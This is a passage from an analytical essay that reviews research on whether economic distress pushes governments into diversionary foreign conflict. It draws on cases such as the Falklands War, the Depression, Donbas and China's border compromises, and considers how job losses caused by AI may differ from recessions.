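If, as Goemans argues, only leaders who fear a violent removal gain from diversion, autocracies should do more of it than democracies. The evidence on disputes does not clearly support this. Elected leaders may misjudge what they stand to gain, or something besides the leader's own calculation may determine how many disputes a country gets into.

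### Rivals that keep out of the way

Even if downturns make governments more willing to enter disputes, researchers may not see more disputes, because a troubled country's rivals might avoid conflict with it. They might keep their ships at a distance or drop a border claim for a while. David Clark (2003) and Benjamin Fordham (2005) both studied how this behavior, called strategic conflict avoidance, might apply to the United States, which other governments watch more closely than any other country.

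Suppose that in an ordinary year a government and its rival have ten incidents at sea, and the government escalates one in ten, producing one dispute. In a recession, its leader becomes willing to escalate one in five, but the rival anticipates this and sends out fewer boats, so there are only five incidents and again one dispute. A researcher comparing the two years would find that the recession had no effect, although the leader's willingness to escalate had doubled.

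The idea that rivals avoid disputes with a country in recession is plausible, but it can be used to explain almost any result, since a rise in disputes can be put down to careless rivals and the lack of one to careful rivals. A proper test would check whether rivals start fewer disputes with a country in recession than with the same country in good times. This is hard to establish because weakness can also invite attack, as Iran's did in 1980.

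Rivals can avoid a troubled government only if they know it is in trouble. Democracies publish their unemployment figures and opinion polls, while autocracies can hide bad news for longer. Rivals should therefore find it easier to avoid disputes with a troubled democracy, and the number of disputes would understate how tempted democratic leaders are to start one. Studies that find more diversion among democracies, such as Oneal and Tir's, would then have found it despite this avoidance.

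A rival can make an armed dispute less likely by keeping its fishing boats at home, but it cannot stop a president from taking milder steps, such as giving a hostile speech or raising a tariff. So if recessions seem to cause few armed disputes mainly because rivals avoid confrontation, that gives little reassurance about trade wars.

### Shocks that governments do not cause

All the studies so far share a weakness because conflict also harms economies. *Price of War* estimates that a war of average intensity reduces output by close to 10% in the country where the fighting takes place and raises consumer prices by about 20%. Trade partners and neighbors also suffer. Companies may stop investing months before a war they see coming. Growth would then slow before the dispute began, as diversionary theory predicts, even though the coming dispute caused the slowdown.

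One way around this is to look for trouble that the government did not cause and that has no other connection with its foreign policy. *Diverting Domestic Turmoil* (Amarasinghe 2021) uses football. The study covers 190 countries month by month from 1997 to 2014 and measures turmoil with a database of events that computers extract from news reports around the world. For each country and month, its measure is the share of reported domestic events aimed at the government that were seriously hostile, such as threats, protests or violence. It measures the government's actions abroad in a similar way, dividing them into verbal and material cooperation and verbal and material conflict.

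Amarasinghe shows that turmoil rises after the national team loses to an opponent of similar strength, a result people could not have predicted. The study then uses only the part of the turmoil linked to these losses to predict how the government behaves abroad. A lost match should not affect foreign policy except by putting the public in a worse mood, so if hostility abroad rises, the turmoil probably caused it. Among other checks, Amarasinghe found that turmoil in the ten weeks before a match did not predict a loss, and that leaving out hostility toward the country that won the match barely changed the results.

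Governments did become more hostile abroad, mainly in words. They targeted weak countries and those close to them in geography, language or religion. The targets did not respond, and the hostility did not reduce the turmoil. This is the best evidence that governments ever use hostility abroad as a diversion, although it depends on the unusual anger that follows a football match. People who have lost their jobs stay angry longer than fans do, and they want something that a government can give them.

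Amarasinghe and Baragwanath (2025), in *Getting Along or Getting Ahead?*, use a shock that is closer to economic distress and find a result in the opposite direction. They cover 18,330 directed pairs of countries from 2001 to 2019, with more than four million monthly observations. They measure how much the prices of each country's oil, mineral and crop exports changed over the previous three months, because a single exporter mostly cannot control world prices for these goods. They compare each pair with itself over time and control for anything that affected the whole world in a given month.

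Amarasinghe and Baragwanath found that governments became more hostile when prices rose and less hostile when they fell, the reverse of what diversionary theory predicts. They measured aggression as the share of one government's reported actions toward another that were hostile. A fairly large price boom, one standard deviation in size, raised that share by about 9%, from an average of 1.85% to about 2.0%. The extra hostility consisted of demands, threats and expressions of disapproval. Shows of force, assaults and fighting did not clearly increase.

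They also tested diversion more directly. If public anger led governments into conflicts abroad, discontent should have risen during booms, but it fell. Governments in a boom also avoided quarrels with major trade partners and investors. The two researchers reject diversion and conclude that these governments were using their good fortune and popularity to gain status.

That conclusion holds for commodity booms, but it doesn't show that governments never divert. A boom could make a government less inclined to distract the public and more inclined to show off, and the study measures only the combined effect. Both papers use Hugo Chávez, then president of Venezuela, as an example. In 2006, when oil prices were high and he was popular, he called George W. Bush "the devil" at the United Nations. In 2010, with inflation and shortages at home and the national team absent from the World Cup, he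 accused the American military of using the tournament as cover for an attack. Chávez is a poor example of either theory because he insulted the United States in both good times and bad.

Commodity booms increased aggression in low- and middle-income countries but reduced it in high-income countries, by about 0.4 percentage points for a boom of the same size. Because the model treats booms and slumps symmetrically, this implies that rich countries became more hostile when the prices of their exports fell, as diversionary theory would predict. Amarasinghe and Baragwanath instead explain the difference by suggesting that rich countries have no need to seek status. The result is weak support for diversion, because commodities are a small part of most rich economies, and a rise in oil prices can hurt a rich country that imports most of its oil. But the countries where AI is likely to displace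 the most office workers soon are mostly rich, and the study's main result is not good evidence against diversion in those countries.

The effect of booms also depended on the type of government. Booms made democracies more aggressive and had an even larger effect on anocracies, which are governments that mix democratic and autocratic features, but they had no significant effect on autocracies. Leaders who depend at least partly on voters seem to be the ones who use foreign policy to impress them, whether the economy is strong or weak.

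### A conflict game in the laboratory

Economic decline might also lead to conflict when there is no public to distract. Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), in *War and Peace*, tested this in a game with 296 students at Shandong University in China, who played in fixed pairs for 21 rounds. In each round, the two players split a pot equally unless at least one of them challenged the other. A challenge shrank the pot by 10% and cost the challenger another 1% of it, and the players divided what was left according to their strength. Over the game, one player's share of the strength fell from 80% to 20% while the other's rose from 20% to 80%, like an established power and a rising one.

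In one version of the game the pot stayed at 20,000 tokens, in another it grew from 10,000 to 30,000, and in a third it shrank from 30,000 to 10,000. Purely selfish players would ignore the difference, because challenging benefits a player with more than about 57% of the strength whatever the size of the pot. They would therefore fight in the first eight rounds and the last eight, or 76% of all rounds.

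The students fought in 73.7% of rounds when the pot was shrinking, 67.8% when it was constant and 58.4% when it was growing. The gap between shrinking and growing was statistically significant, but the gap between constant and growing was not. In the opening round, 83% of the stronger players challenged when they knew the pot would shrink, and 56% did when they knew it would grow. Pairs that fought in the opening round fought in 78% of the remaining rounds, compared with 38% of rounds for pairs that did not.

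Jiang and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. A strong player may hold back early in the hope that the rising player will hold back later. Under the game's rules, when the pot grows, the strong player gains about 11,300 tokens by challenging in the first eight rounds, but loses about 48,900 if the other player then challenges in the last eight. When the pot shrinks, the early gain is about 25,600 and the later loss about 23,200. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only when most of the wealth is still to come.

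The game has no voters, unemployment or elections, so it cannot test diversion, but it offers a rival explanation for some of the statistics. Two governments may fight more often when their economies are slowing simply because they expect to gain less from future peace. This reason for conflict depends on the total amount there is to share, so it becomes weaker if AI destroys jobs while national income grows quickly.

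In a related survey of 813 Americans, respondents put the chance that tensions between the United States and China would escalate into conflict within ten years at about 32% if the world economy grew and about 45% if it declined. This shows that ordinary people connect decline with conflict, but it is weak evidence about whether decline leads governments into conflict.

### Why the results conflict

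Disputes are so rare that even a real effect is hard to detect. In the earlier example, a recession raises the yearly risk from 1% to 1.4%. A single country with twenty possible opponents over fifty years fills a thousand rows of the table. If one year in seven is a recession, about 140 of those rows fall in recessions. They would contain 1.4 disputes on average without the effect and two with it, a difference too small for any statistical method to detect reliably. With 10,000 rows in recession, the averages would be 100 disputes and 140, while chance alone would typically move the number by about ten. So researchers need data on many countries over many decades, and they have to assume that recessions affected, say, Brazil in the 1960s and Poland in the 1990s in the same way.

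Even the larger studies contain less information than their row counts suggest, because a single recession appears in every row where the affected country is the possible initiator. Wars are also much rarer than militarized disputes, so hardly any study can estimate how a recession affects the risk of war itself.

Researchers also have many reasonable ways to run the analysis. A researcher who can choose among four measures of economic trouble, three time lags, four definitions of conflict, three groups of countries and two statistical models has 288 possible analyses. If recessions had no effect at all, about fourteen of these would be statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and about half of those would seem to show that recessions cause conflict. A researcher could arrive at one of these results without cheating, just by trying a few versions and believing the one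 that makes sense.

Crisher and Souva (2017), in *Domestic Political Problems and the Uneven Contenders Paradox*, blame the inconsistent findings on incomplete theory and flawed tests. Their point about theory is fair, since early researchers often tested whether troubled leaders use force without considering whom they would target. Mixed results are also roughly what we would expect if downturns slightly raised the risk of armed disputes, because some studies would detect the effect and others would miss it. A large effect is much harder to reconcile with these results. If recessions tripled the risk, for example, six decades of research would probably have found the effect in most kinds of data.

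Reilly (2025) points out that studies of diversion concentrate on democracies and on war. The two studies that also counted hostile words found that the change was in the words.

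## Repression, reform, concession or conflict: how troubled governments choose

Most governments that run into a recession never threaten another country, partly because they have other ways to deal with angry citizens. They can arrest those citizens, spend money on them or give in to their demands. Some governments in trouble have settled with an old enemy because they needed its help or could not afford to continue the dispute. A leader tempted by a foreign conflict has to weigh it against these options, and the choice will differ between a rich democracy and a poor dictatorship.

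### What else a government can do

Repression means using police, courts, censors or soldiers against opponents. It carries little political risk for a ruler with loyal security forces and no independent judges. An elected leader who tried it would have to defend it in court and at the next election.

Reform and spending, such as unemployment benefits and public works, deal with the grievance itself, but they require money or credit, officials who can run the programs, and usually a legislative majority. Concessions give opponents some of what they demand, such as an early election or the resignation of a hated minister. They cost the treasury little, but they take some power from the leader and may encourage opponents to ask for more.

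Making concessions to a foreign rival is the opposite of diversionary conflict. M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) why a troubled leader might do it. A government with a claim to another country's land can delay, escalate or compromise. Delay is usually the most attractive option, because escalation risks defeat and compromise lets domestic critics accuse the leader of giving away the nation's territory. Trouble at home makes delay less attractive, because a hostile neighbor might shelter rebels, while a friendly one might expel them or buy more exports. The leader may then compromise on the land in return for the neighbor's help, which Fravel calls "diversionary peace."

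| Response | Cheap when | Expensive when |
|---|---|---|
| Repression | Security forces are loyal and courts are weak | Judges, voters or soldiers may turn against the leader |
| Reform and spending | The state can tax or borrow, and has capable officials | The treasury is empty or the legislature is deadlocked |
| Concessions at home | Opponents want something limited | Opponents want the leader gone |
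| Conciliating a rival | The rival can offer trade, recognition or a secure border | The public or the army will not accept giving anything up |
| Foreign quarrel | A dispute already exists and the other side will not hit back hard | The other side is strong, or voters see no reason for a quarrel |

Amy Oakes, a political scientist at the College of William & Mary, built her 2012 book *Diversionary War* around a similar "menu". Earlier researchers had mostly recorded what leaders did, and she wanted to know which options those leaders had passed over. Two of her thirteen hypotheses concern money, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, a US Air Force journal. Rich and poor states should be equally likely to stage a diversionary spectacle, but poor states should be more likely to fight a diversionary war. This makes sense if poor governments cannot afford to relieve unrest through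 spending, while nearly any government can afford a show of force. If the hypotheses hold, mass unemployment would be more likely to lead the United States to speeches and naval displays than to war.

Oakes's examples of diversion include President James Buchanan's military expedition to Utah in the 1850s. Utah was American territory, so the target of a diversionary operation can be domestic.

She concludes that diversionary war does not work because it increased unrest in the long run in the cases she studied. But governments that go to war over unrest were probably in deeper trouble to begin with, so some of the later unrest might have happened anyway. Leaders still choose war, and one reason may be that they don't care much about the long run when, for example, an election is three months away.

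### Argentina in 1982

In the spring of 1982, Argentina's junta, the committee of military commanders that ran the country, seemed to have few options left besides conflict. The economy was getting worse, and on March 30 the authorities put down a demonstration against the junta. Three days later, Argentine troops landed on the Falkland Islands, which Britain had taken by force in 1833. Jack Levy called the war an archetypal example of diversion, and T. V. Paul concluded that it happened "mostly for domestic reasons." *The Origins of the South Atlantic War* (Arquilla and Rasmussen 2001) sets out the case for diversion before arguing against it.

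*The Limits of Diversion* (Fravel, 2010) tests diversionary war theory on Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falklands and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus, chosen because the theory should explain both easily. The paper finds little support for the theory in either case, which leaves less reason to trust it elsewhere.

Two years later Argentina declassified the records of a commission that had investigated the war soon after the defeat. The junta's members and the officers who planned the landing had testified to it in secret and under oath. Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino (2019), in *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?*, used this testimony to date the decision. The junta formally decided to prepare an invasion on January 5, 1982, but three admirals dated the real decision to late December. General Leopoldo Galtieri had become president on December 22, and nobody was marching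 against him yet. The junta first planned to land on May 15, but chose an earlier date because of a confrontation with Britain over the island of South Georgia, where a party of Argentine scrap metal workers had landed. The demonstration did not cause the invasion, because the commanders had already fixed the new date when it took place.

Schenoni and colleagues add that the same military had been aggressive when it was popular. Public support for the regime was at its peak in December 1978, a few months after Argentina won the football World Cup. That month the military sent a fleet to seize islands it disputed with Chile. A storm stopped the fleet twenty nautical miles from the Chilean coast, and mediation by the pope then averted a war.

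The junta also did not prepare to use the landing for propaganda. The economy minister heard about the landing only afterward. A few hours before it, the interior minister went to see Galtieri about the trade unions, and Galtieri asked him why he had to bring up the problem that day of all days.

This evidence is strong on timing but weaker on motive. Officers explaining a lost war to investigators would rather say they had fought for the nation than for their own popularity. The need for secrecy could explain why the economy minister knew nothing. In 1978, when the regime was popular, the head of the navy formally proposed taking the Falklands and the other two members of the junta voted him down, but the junta's position had changed by December 1981.

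The change may have been inside the regime. Schenoni and colleagues cite recent historical work suggesting that Galtieri accepted the navy's invasion plan in return for its support for his presidency. If that is right, he acted abroad to secure his position at home, which comes close to diversion as defined earlier. But he was trying to please admirals, not the unemployed. Researchers who measure trouble by unemployment, protests or opinion polls would miss such a bargain.

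The junta's expectations about Britain's response also matter, because a leader going to war for popularity would want an easy victory. Arquilla and Rasmussen believe the junta assumed that Britain would probably accept the loss. Schenoni and colleagues disagree, counting at least six intelligence reports between 1979 and 1981 that warned of a large British response. The junta's own planning directive also mentioned the possibility. Officers had little reason to invent this evidence, since it made them look reckless.

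Under either pair of explanations, the junta had a month to reconsider. The British fleet took weeks to arrive, and the junta turned down several proposals from mediators. By then it would have had to explain a withdrawal to the crowds that had cheered the landing. Domestic politics may therefore have prolonged the war without starting it, which is closer to what Downs and Rocke originally meant by gambling for resurrection.

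Arquilla and Rasmussen offer a different reason for the war: the gap in power between the two countries had narrowed enough to give Argentina a reasonable chance of winning. They concede that the timing was poor, because Britain had announced cuts to its forces for later that year. Schenoni and colleagues instead stress Argentina's decline within its region. They draw on prospect theory, which holds that people take greater risks to recover a loss than to make a gain. Argentines widely recognized the islands as a loss. A small group of officers made the decision, with few civilians present to challenge it.

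Argentina's junta lost the Falklands War and gave up power under pressure, and the country returned to elected government in 1983. In Britain, where more than three million people were out of work, Margaret Thatcher's government had been unpopular before the war. She became very popular after Britain retook the territory Argentina had invaded, and she won the 1983 election by a wide margin, though a recovering economy and a divided opposition also helped her.

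### Three governments in the Depression

In the early 1930s about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and in Germany the share was at least as high. Franklin Roosevelt, who became president in March 1933, responded with relief payments, public works and eventually Social Security. Abroad he was less assertive than several of his predecessors. He withdrew the marines from Haiti in 1934, and the following year Congress began passing neutrality laws to keep the country out of foreign wars. Roosevelt could carry out reforms because the government could borrow and his party controlled Congress, and the United States had no lost territory to recover.

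Adolf Hitler took office in January 1933 with about six million Germans unemployed. By the time German troops entered Austria in 1938, employers were short of workers. If Hitler had been diverting attention from unemployment, the aggression should have come while unemployment was high and faded as people found jobs. The Depression had helped bring to power a party that already wanted expansion. Mass unemployment can also lead to war without diversion, when voters in distress choose different leaders who then pursue their own aims.

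Germany also shows that spending and conflict can go together. Much of the public money that put Germans back to work went into weapons. The historian Tim Mason later argued that the strain of rearmament, including labor shortages and discontent among workers, helped push Hitler into war in 1939. The historian Richard Overy replied that the regime faced no such crisis. If Mason was right, the war was partly diversionary, but the trouble came from having too few workers.

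Japan's expansion fits the timing better. In September 1931, with silk prices collapsing and farm families in misery, Japanese officers in Manchuria blew up a stretch of railway, blamed Chinese soldiers and occupied the region. The cabinet in Tokyo had not ordered this and fell within three months, so the government was losing control of its army rather than using it to distract voters. By the time full-scale war with China began in 1937, the Japanese economy had been growing for several years.

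*When Is Domestic Political Unrest Related to International Conflict?*, a study of Japanese foreign policy from 1890 to 1941, argues for a narrower version of the theory. In this version, diversion is more likely when the unrest comes from within a government's winning coalition (the people whose support it needs to stay in power) and the government refuses their demands. Morgan and Bickers made a similar argument about American presidents and their own party.

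Economic distress alone cannot explain why the three governments behaved so differently. Output fell far more in the United States than in Japan, yet the United States was the least aggressive of the three. Institutions and old ambitions explain more. Japan's cabinet could not control its army, and Hitler had published his plans for expansion in the 1920s, before the Depression.

### Russian protests and the war in Donbas

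Research on diversionary conflict has usually counted new disputes. *Diversionary Escalation* (Ayers, Blair and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a conflict already under way, the war in Donbas, a region of eastern Ukraine where Russian-backed separatists fought the Ukrainian government from 2014. The war killed more than 14,000 people before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and for years neither side gained ground.

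Monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) watched the ceasefire line with patrols, sensors and aerial surveillance, and reported violations every day. Ayers and colleagues turned these reports into a dataset of 1.87 million violations between April 2015 and February 2022, roughly 750 a day, with the place, target, side responsible and tactic for each. They then matched the violations with detailed data on opposition protests inside Russia.

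After protests in Russia grew, separatist violence in Donbas increased and Russian television, radio and newspapers became more hostile toward Ukraine. Separatist commanders might have stepped up their attacks for their own reasons, but that would not explain why Russian media changed at the same time. Together, the two findings are stronger evidence of a deliberate policy in Moscow than either would be alone.

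The size of the effect matters as much as its direction, but the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, calls the pattern striking without giving a number. With so many violations, even a very small increase could be statistically detectable. But there were far fewer waves of protest, so the study has less independent evidence than the 1.87 million incidents suggest.

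The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarizes the study's reasoning. Starting a war is a heavy burden on a government, and escalating an existing one is a much lighter burden. A proxy war, fought through an armed group in another country, is lighter still because the government can deny responsibility. In the researchers' model, this kind of escalation helps regimes that are about to fall and regimes that would survive anyway but face serious opposition. The second kind is much more common, and a test that looked only for desperate leaders would miss it.

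Earlier theories assumed that leaders choose between diversion and repression, but Vladimir Putin's government used both at once, along with disinformation. This weakens one reason to doubt that job losses from AI could lead to diversionary conflict, which is that many governments will have the money for benefits or the police to contain protests. Governments with those options could still start a foreign quarrel as well. The chance that a leader picks hostility "over" other responses, as the fifth premise puts it, is therefore too strict a test.

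The trigger in Russia was organized protest, however, and unemployment does not always lead to that. People who lose their jobs one office at a time may stay at home instead of protesting. The Russian government also had a conflict in which it could raise the violence slightly at little risk to itself. The United States and China have many disputes that either could escalate, but no comparable proxy war.

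### China's concessions under pressure

China is the most important case for AI safety cooperation, and its history is evidence against the idea that a frightened government becomes aggressive. Fravel examined the 23 territorial disputes that China had between 1949 and 2005 and found that it offered to compromise in 17, usually accepting less than half of the disputed land.

| Type of dispute | Number | China offered a compromise | Settled |
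|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland (Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macao) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Land borders | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the offers came when the regime felt insecure. During the Tibetan revolt of 1959, rebels controlled most of Tibet outside the main towns and highways. China had put off Nepal's request for border talks three years earlier, but now it settled quickly with Nepal and Burma, taking 6% of the land disputed with Nepal and 18% of the land disputed with Burma. Nepal also let Chinese troops carry out limited operations against Tibetan rebels on its territory. China offered to swap claims with India too, but India refused.

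The nearest parallel to an economic shock is the aftermath of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's failed campaign for rapid growth. Between 20 and 30 million people starved, and output fell by 27% in 1961 alone. Early the next year, three foreign policy advisers wrote to Premier Zhou Enlai that China needed calmer relations abroad to recover at home. Within months China was pressing Mongolia, North Korea and Pakistan to discuss borders, though it had turned down earlier approaches from all three and could have used any of them as a scapegoat. It gave up about 12,000 square kilometers to Mongolia.

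China compromised abroad again after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. Western governments had imposed sanctions, communist governments in Europe were collapsing, and Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms depended on foreign capital and markets. China dropped its demand that the Soviet Union settle the whole border in one package and agreed to deal with the eastern part first. Foreign Minister Qian Qichen said in 1990 that "diplomacy is the extension of internal affairs."

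Only three of China's attempts to compromise, in 1956, 1957 and 2004, came when it faced no serious threat at home, and it made no new offers from the mid-1960s until the late 1980s. China made its first offers before its split with the Soviet Union had become serious, and it negotiated with the Soviet Union too. Both facts count against the usual alternative explanation for the early deals, that China wanted friends against the Soviet Union.

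The later deals are weaker evidence. Mikhail Gorbachev made the first move on the Soviet border in 1986. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan became independent only in 1991, so China could not have settled with them sooner, regardless of unrest in neighbouring Xinjiang. Fravel also has to set aside the first years of the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1969, when China was in chaos and offered no concessions. He argues that its leaders created the chaos on purpose and that the foreign ministry stopped working at the height of it. That is plausible, but excusing exceptions makes his theory harder to refute.

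China still used military force in some disputes when its government was insecure at home. In the autumn of 1962, while conceding land to other neighbors, it attacked India, which had refused unconditional talks. In 1995 and 1996, it fired missiles into the waters near Taiwan while making border agreements in Central Asia. Fravel expects that almost no domestic threat would lead China to compromise over Taiwan, because the Communist Party has tied its legitimacy to national unification. He also expects little compromise over the offshore islands, since conceding them would do little to help the regime. Taiwan and the offshore islands are the disputes most likely to involve the United States.

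The 2005 article also covers only compromise, so it cannot show whether trouble at home made China more or less likely to use force. *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (Fravel 2008) examines both compromise and force, and concludes that China had used force less often than many scholars would have expected.

Mass unemployment in Chinese cities would resemble the crises of 1962 and 1989 more than the revolt in Tibet. Large trading partners could help by continuing to buy Chinese goods, but neighbors could not help by closing their borders, the way they could in Tibet. Beijing would have a reason to improve relations with the United States, its rival and one of its biggest customers, while conceding nothing on Taiwan. It would have less reason to do so if Washington had already shut out Chinese goods. China is also far richer and stronger than it was in 1962 or 1989, and may feel less need to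 win goodwill through concessions.

### What Chinese citizens want

Many people who worry about a Chinese slowdown assume that an unhappy public would demand a tougher foreign policy and that the Communist Party would supply one. Alkon and Logan (2025), in *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, tested the first assumption in a survey experiment with Chinese citizens. They used multimedia material about two sources of discontent, the coronavirus and an economic slowdown, then compared respondents' views on foreign policy.

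The material had strong direct effects, but the researchers found no sign that conditions at home changed which foreign policies people preferred. This result held across hundreds of versions of the analysis and in different subgroups.

The survey is good evidence that bad economic news does not by itself make Chinese people want confrontation. It is weaker evidence about people who have been out of work for a year, because watching a report on a slowdown is a much milder experience. Diversion also does not require the public to ask for a fight. Russians, for example, did not protest in favor of more shelling in Donbas. A leader might create the demand through state media, or might care mainly about generals and party officials, whom a survey of the public does not reach.

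### Whether insecure leaders are more cautious

China's caution may be part of a wider pattern, as it fits Chiozza and Goemans's 2003 finding that leaders at greater risk of losing office start fewer crises. Fravel's account of China suggests why. An insecure leader may need the army at home, may want foreign money or recognition, and has more to fear from a defeat. *Avoiding Diversionary Targets* (2004), also by Chiozza and Goemans, examines selection effects, meaning that the crises researchers can observe are not a random sample of those that might have happened.

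One objection to their first finding is that it combines leaders with different kinds of insecurity. If most insecure leaders worry about elections, their caution could hide a more aggressive minority who fear a coup, the group that Goemans later singled out.

The Donbas study suggests another answer, because Moscow's extra shelling took place in a conflict that had begun years before, whereas Chiozza and Goemans counted the start of crises. An insecure leader could avoid new crises and still make an old one worse. The two findings are therefore compatible, and suggest that a government shaken by AI layoffs is more likely to aggravate an existing conflict than to start a new one.

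Insecure leaders on both sides of a great rivalry have also chosen to cooperate. Fravel cites the historian Jeremi Suri, whose *Power and Protest* (2003) traces détente, the easing of the Cold War around 1970, partly to the unrest that governments faced at home in the 1960s. Leaders who were losing authority over their citizens found it useful to be seen making peace with each other. In 1972, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons. Détente had other causes, including the cost of the arms race and the Soviet Union's fear of China, so unrest at home was at most one of several.

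## How unemployment caused by AI differs from a recession

Most studies of economic trouble and conflict measure the trouble by slow or falling growth. AI could put millions of people out of work while the economy grows quickly, and by that measure the worst years for workers would count as good years. So it matters which feature of a recession changes how leaders behave, and whether AI job loss (employment or pay lost because AI does the work) has the same feature.

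### Three kinds of distress

A country's output can fall, its employment can fall, or income can shift from workers to owners, so that wages shrink as a share of national income while profits grow. In a recession, output and employment fall together because companies that sell less need fewer workers. Profits usually fall too, so workers and owners are hurt at the same time.

AI could cut employment without cutting output. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), which draws on evidence from 41 countries, splits AI's effect on a company's demand for workers into a company-wide productivity effect, which can raise demand for all workers, and a change in the tasks left for each type of worker. If AI helps an insurer sell 20% more policies but cuts the clerical hours behind each policy by 30%, the insurer needs 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times as many clerical hours, a fall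 of 16%. It may also need more salespeople. Total employment in the country falls only if the clerks cannot find work elsewhere.

If workers displaced by AI find new jobs at lower pay, the unemployment rate will hardly move and the damage will appear only in their wages. American hourly wages grew by 3% in the year to November 2026 while prices rose by about 3.7%, according to Rainey, so an hour of work bought slightly less than a year earlier. That alone isn't evidence of AI's effect, since Americans have struggled with inflation for about five years.

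### How many jobs AI has taken so far

Official figures show no wave of unemployment in either of the countries that matter most for AI safety cooperation. The American rate of 4.0% in November 2026 makes the job market look better than it is because so many people left the labor force, but AI may not be why they left. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker notes that employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over the previous three months. He says that is enough, by most estimates, to keep unemployment from rising when there is almost no net immigration. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, thinks the economy cannot create many jobs because most people who want one have one.

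In China, urban unemployment was 5.1% in October and averaged 5.2% over the first ten months of the year, the same as in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). The government's target for the year is around 5.5%. Unemployment is much higher among young people. In October it was 17.2% for people aged 16 to 24, 7.3% for those aged 25 to 29 and 3.9% for those aged 30 to 59, according to the official rates in TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026).

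A month earlier, *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) had linked the rise in youth unemployment to the graduates who enter the job market every summer. *China's youth unemployment rate edges down in May as economic strains persist* (Wu, 2026) said wars and geopolitical strife had made it harder for them to find work. Neither explanation rules out AI, but a national unemployment rate can't distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by a weak economy. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't.

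The best-known comparison is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses monthly records of individual workers through September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI can do and tracks employment after generative AI spread. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to others, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Companies employed fewer people instead of cutting pay, and the losses were in jobs where AI replaces the worker's effort rather than assisting it.

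Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for shocks to each company. If a company loses a big customer and cuts jobs everywhere, the cuts affect AI-exposed and unexposed workers alike, so they don't skew the comparison between the two groups. The researchers also got similar results after leaving out technology companies and jobs that people can do from home.

A 16% relative fall can come from a much smaller absolute fall. If exposed jobs shrank by 6% while other jobs grew by 12%, the relative fall would be 16%, because 0.94 / 1.12 is about 0.84. The group is also small, since workers aged 22 to 25 hold very roughly 8% of American jobs. If a third of them were in highly exposed occupations, losing 16% of those jobs would reduce total employment by about 0.4%. A loss of that size could hurt many graduates without causing a government to fall.

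Timing is the main weakness of the claim that AI worsened conditions in entry-level jobs. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) points out that conditions in the entry-level jobs exposed to AI had begun to worsen in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Interest rates were rising then, and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back.

Remote work could also explain the fall in entry-level hiring, since it makes junior staff more expensive to train and spread shortly before generative AI did. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study by Lambert and Schindler of job postings and new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025, which found that remote work explained the fall better than AI did. But the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can do (the correlation in their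 data is 0.7), so the two causes are hard to separate. The Stanford result holds when remote jobs are excluded, which suggests that remote work isn't the whole explanation.

Other researchers find smaller effects or none:

- Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared trends among Danish workers before and after AI adoption and concluded that AI was not the main reason for falling employment early in careers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarizes their study alongside one by Iscenko and Millet, who found that postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022.
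- Ando and colleagues, whose work *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes, studied online job postings in 110 economies. Postings in more exposed occupations did decline relative to others after the release of ChatGPT, but junior postings did not fall significantly more than senior ones.
- In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found in October 2026 that companies had cut permanent hiring of young people most in exposed occupations. Fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and companies that used AI intensively had about as many employees in total as other companies.

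Fairlie and Wu (2026) ran the most recent test, in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate to study June, July and August 2026, when new graduates are most likely to be looking for work. If AI had hurt these graduates, their unemployment should have risen compared with earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees. It did not rise significantly in any of these comparisons. Including people who said they wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

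These findings are compatible because a company can stop hiring juniors without laying anyone off. Employment among young people then falls slowly in payroll data, while unemployment barely changes because those who would have had the jobs take other work or stay at university. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but the reduction is small relative to the whole labor market, and Fairlie and Wu's result makes a large effect on American graduates up to August 2026 unlikely.

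### What employers and workers report

Employers blame AI for far more job cuts than they used to. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced layoffs and the reasons companies give. In its latest count, American employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, 71% more than in October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They attributed 20,992 of those, or 28%, to AI, more than 16 times the October figure, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), which covers the same data. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November, up 160% on a year earlier, and for 214,218 since 2023.

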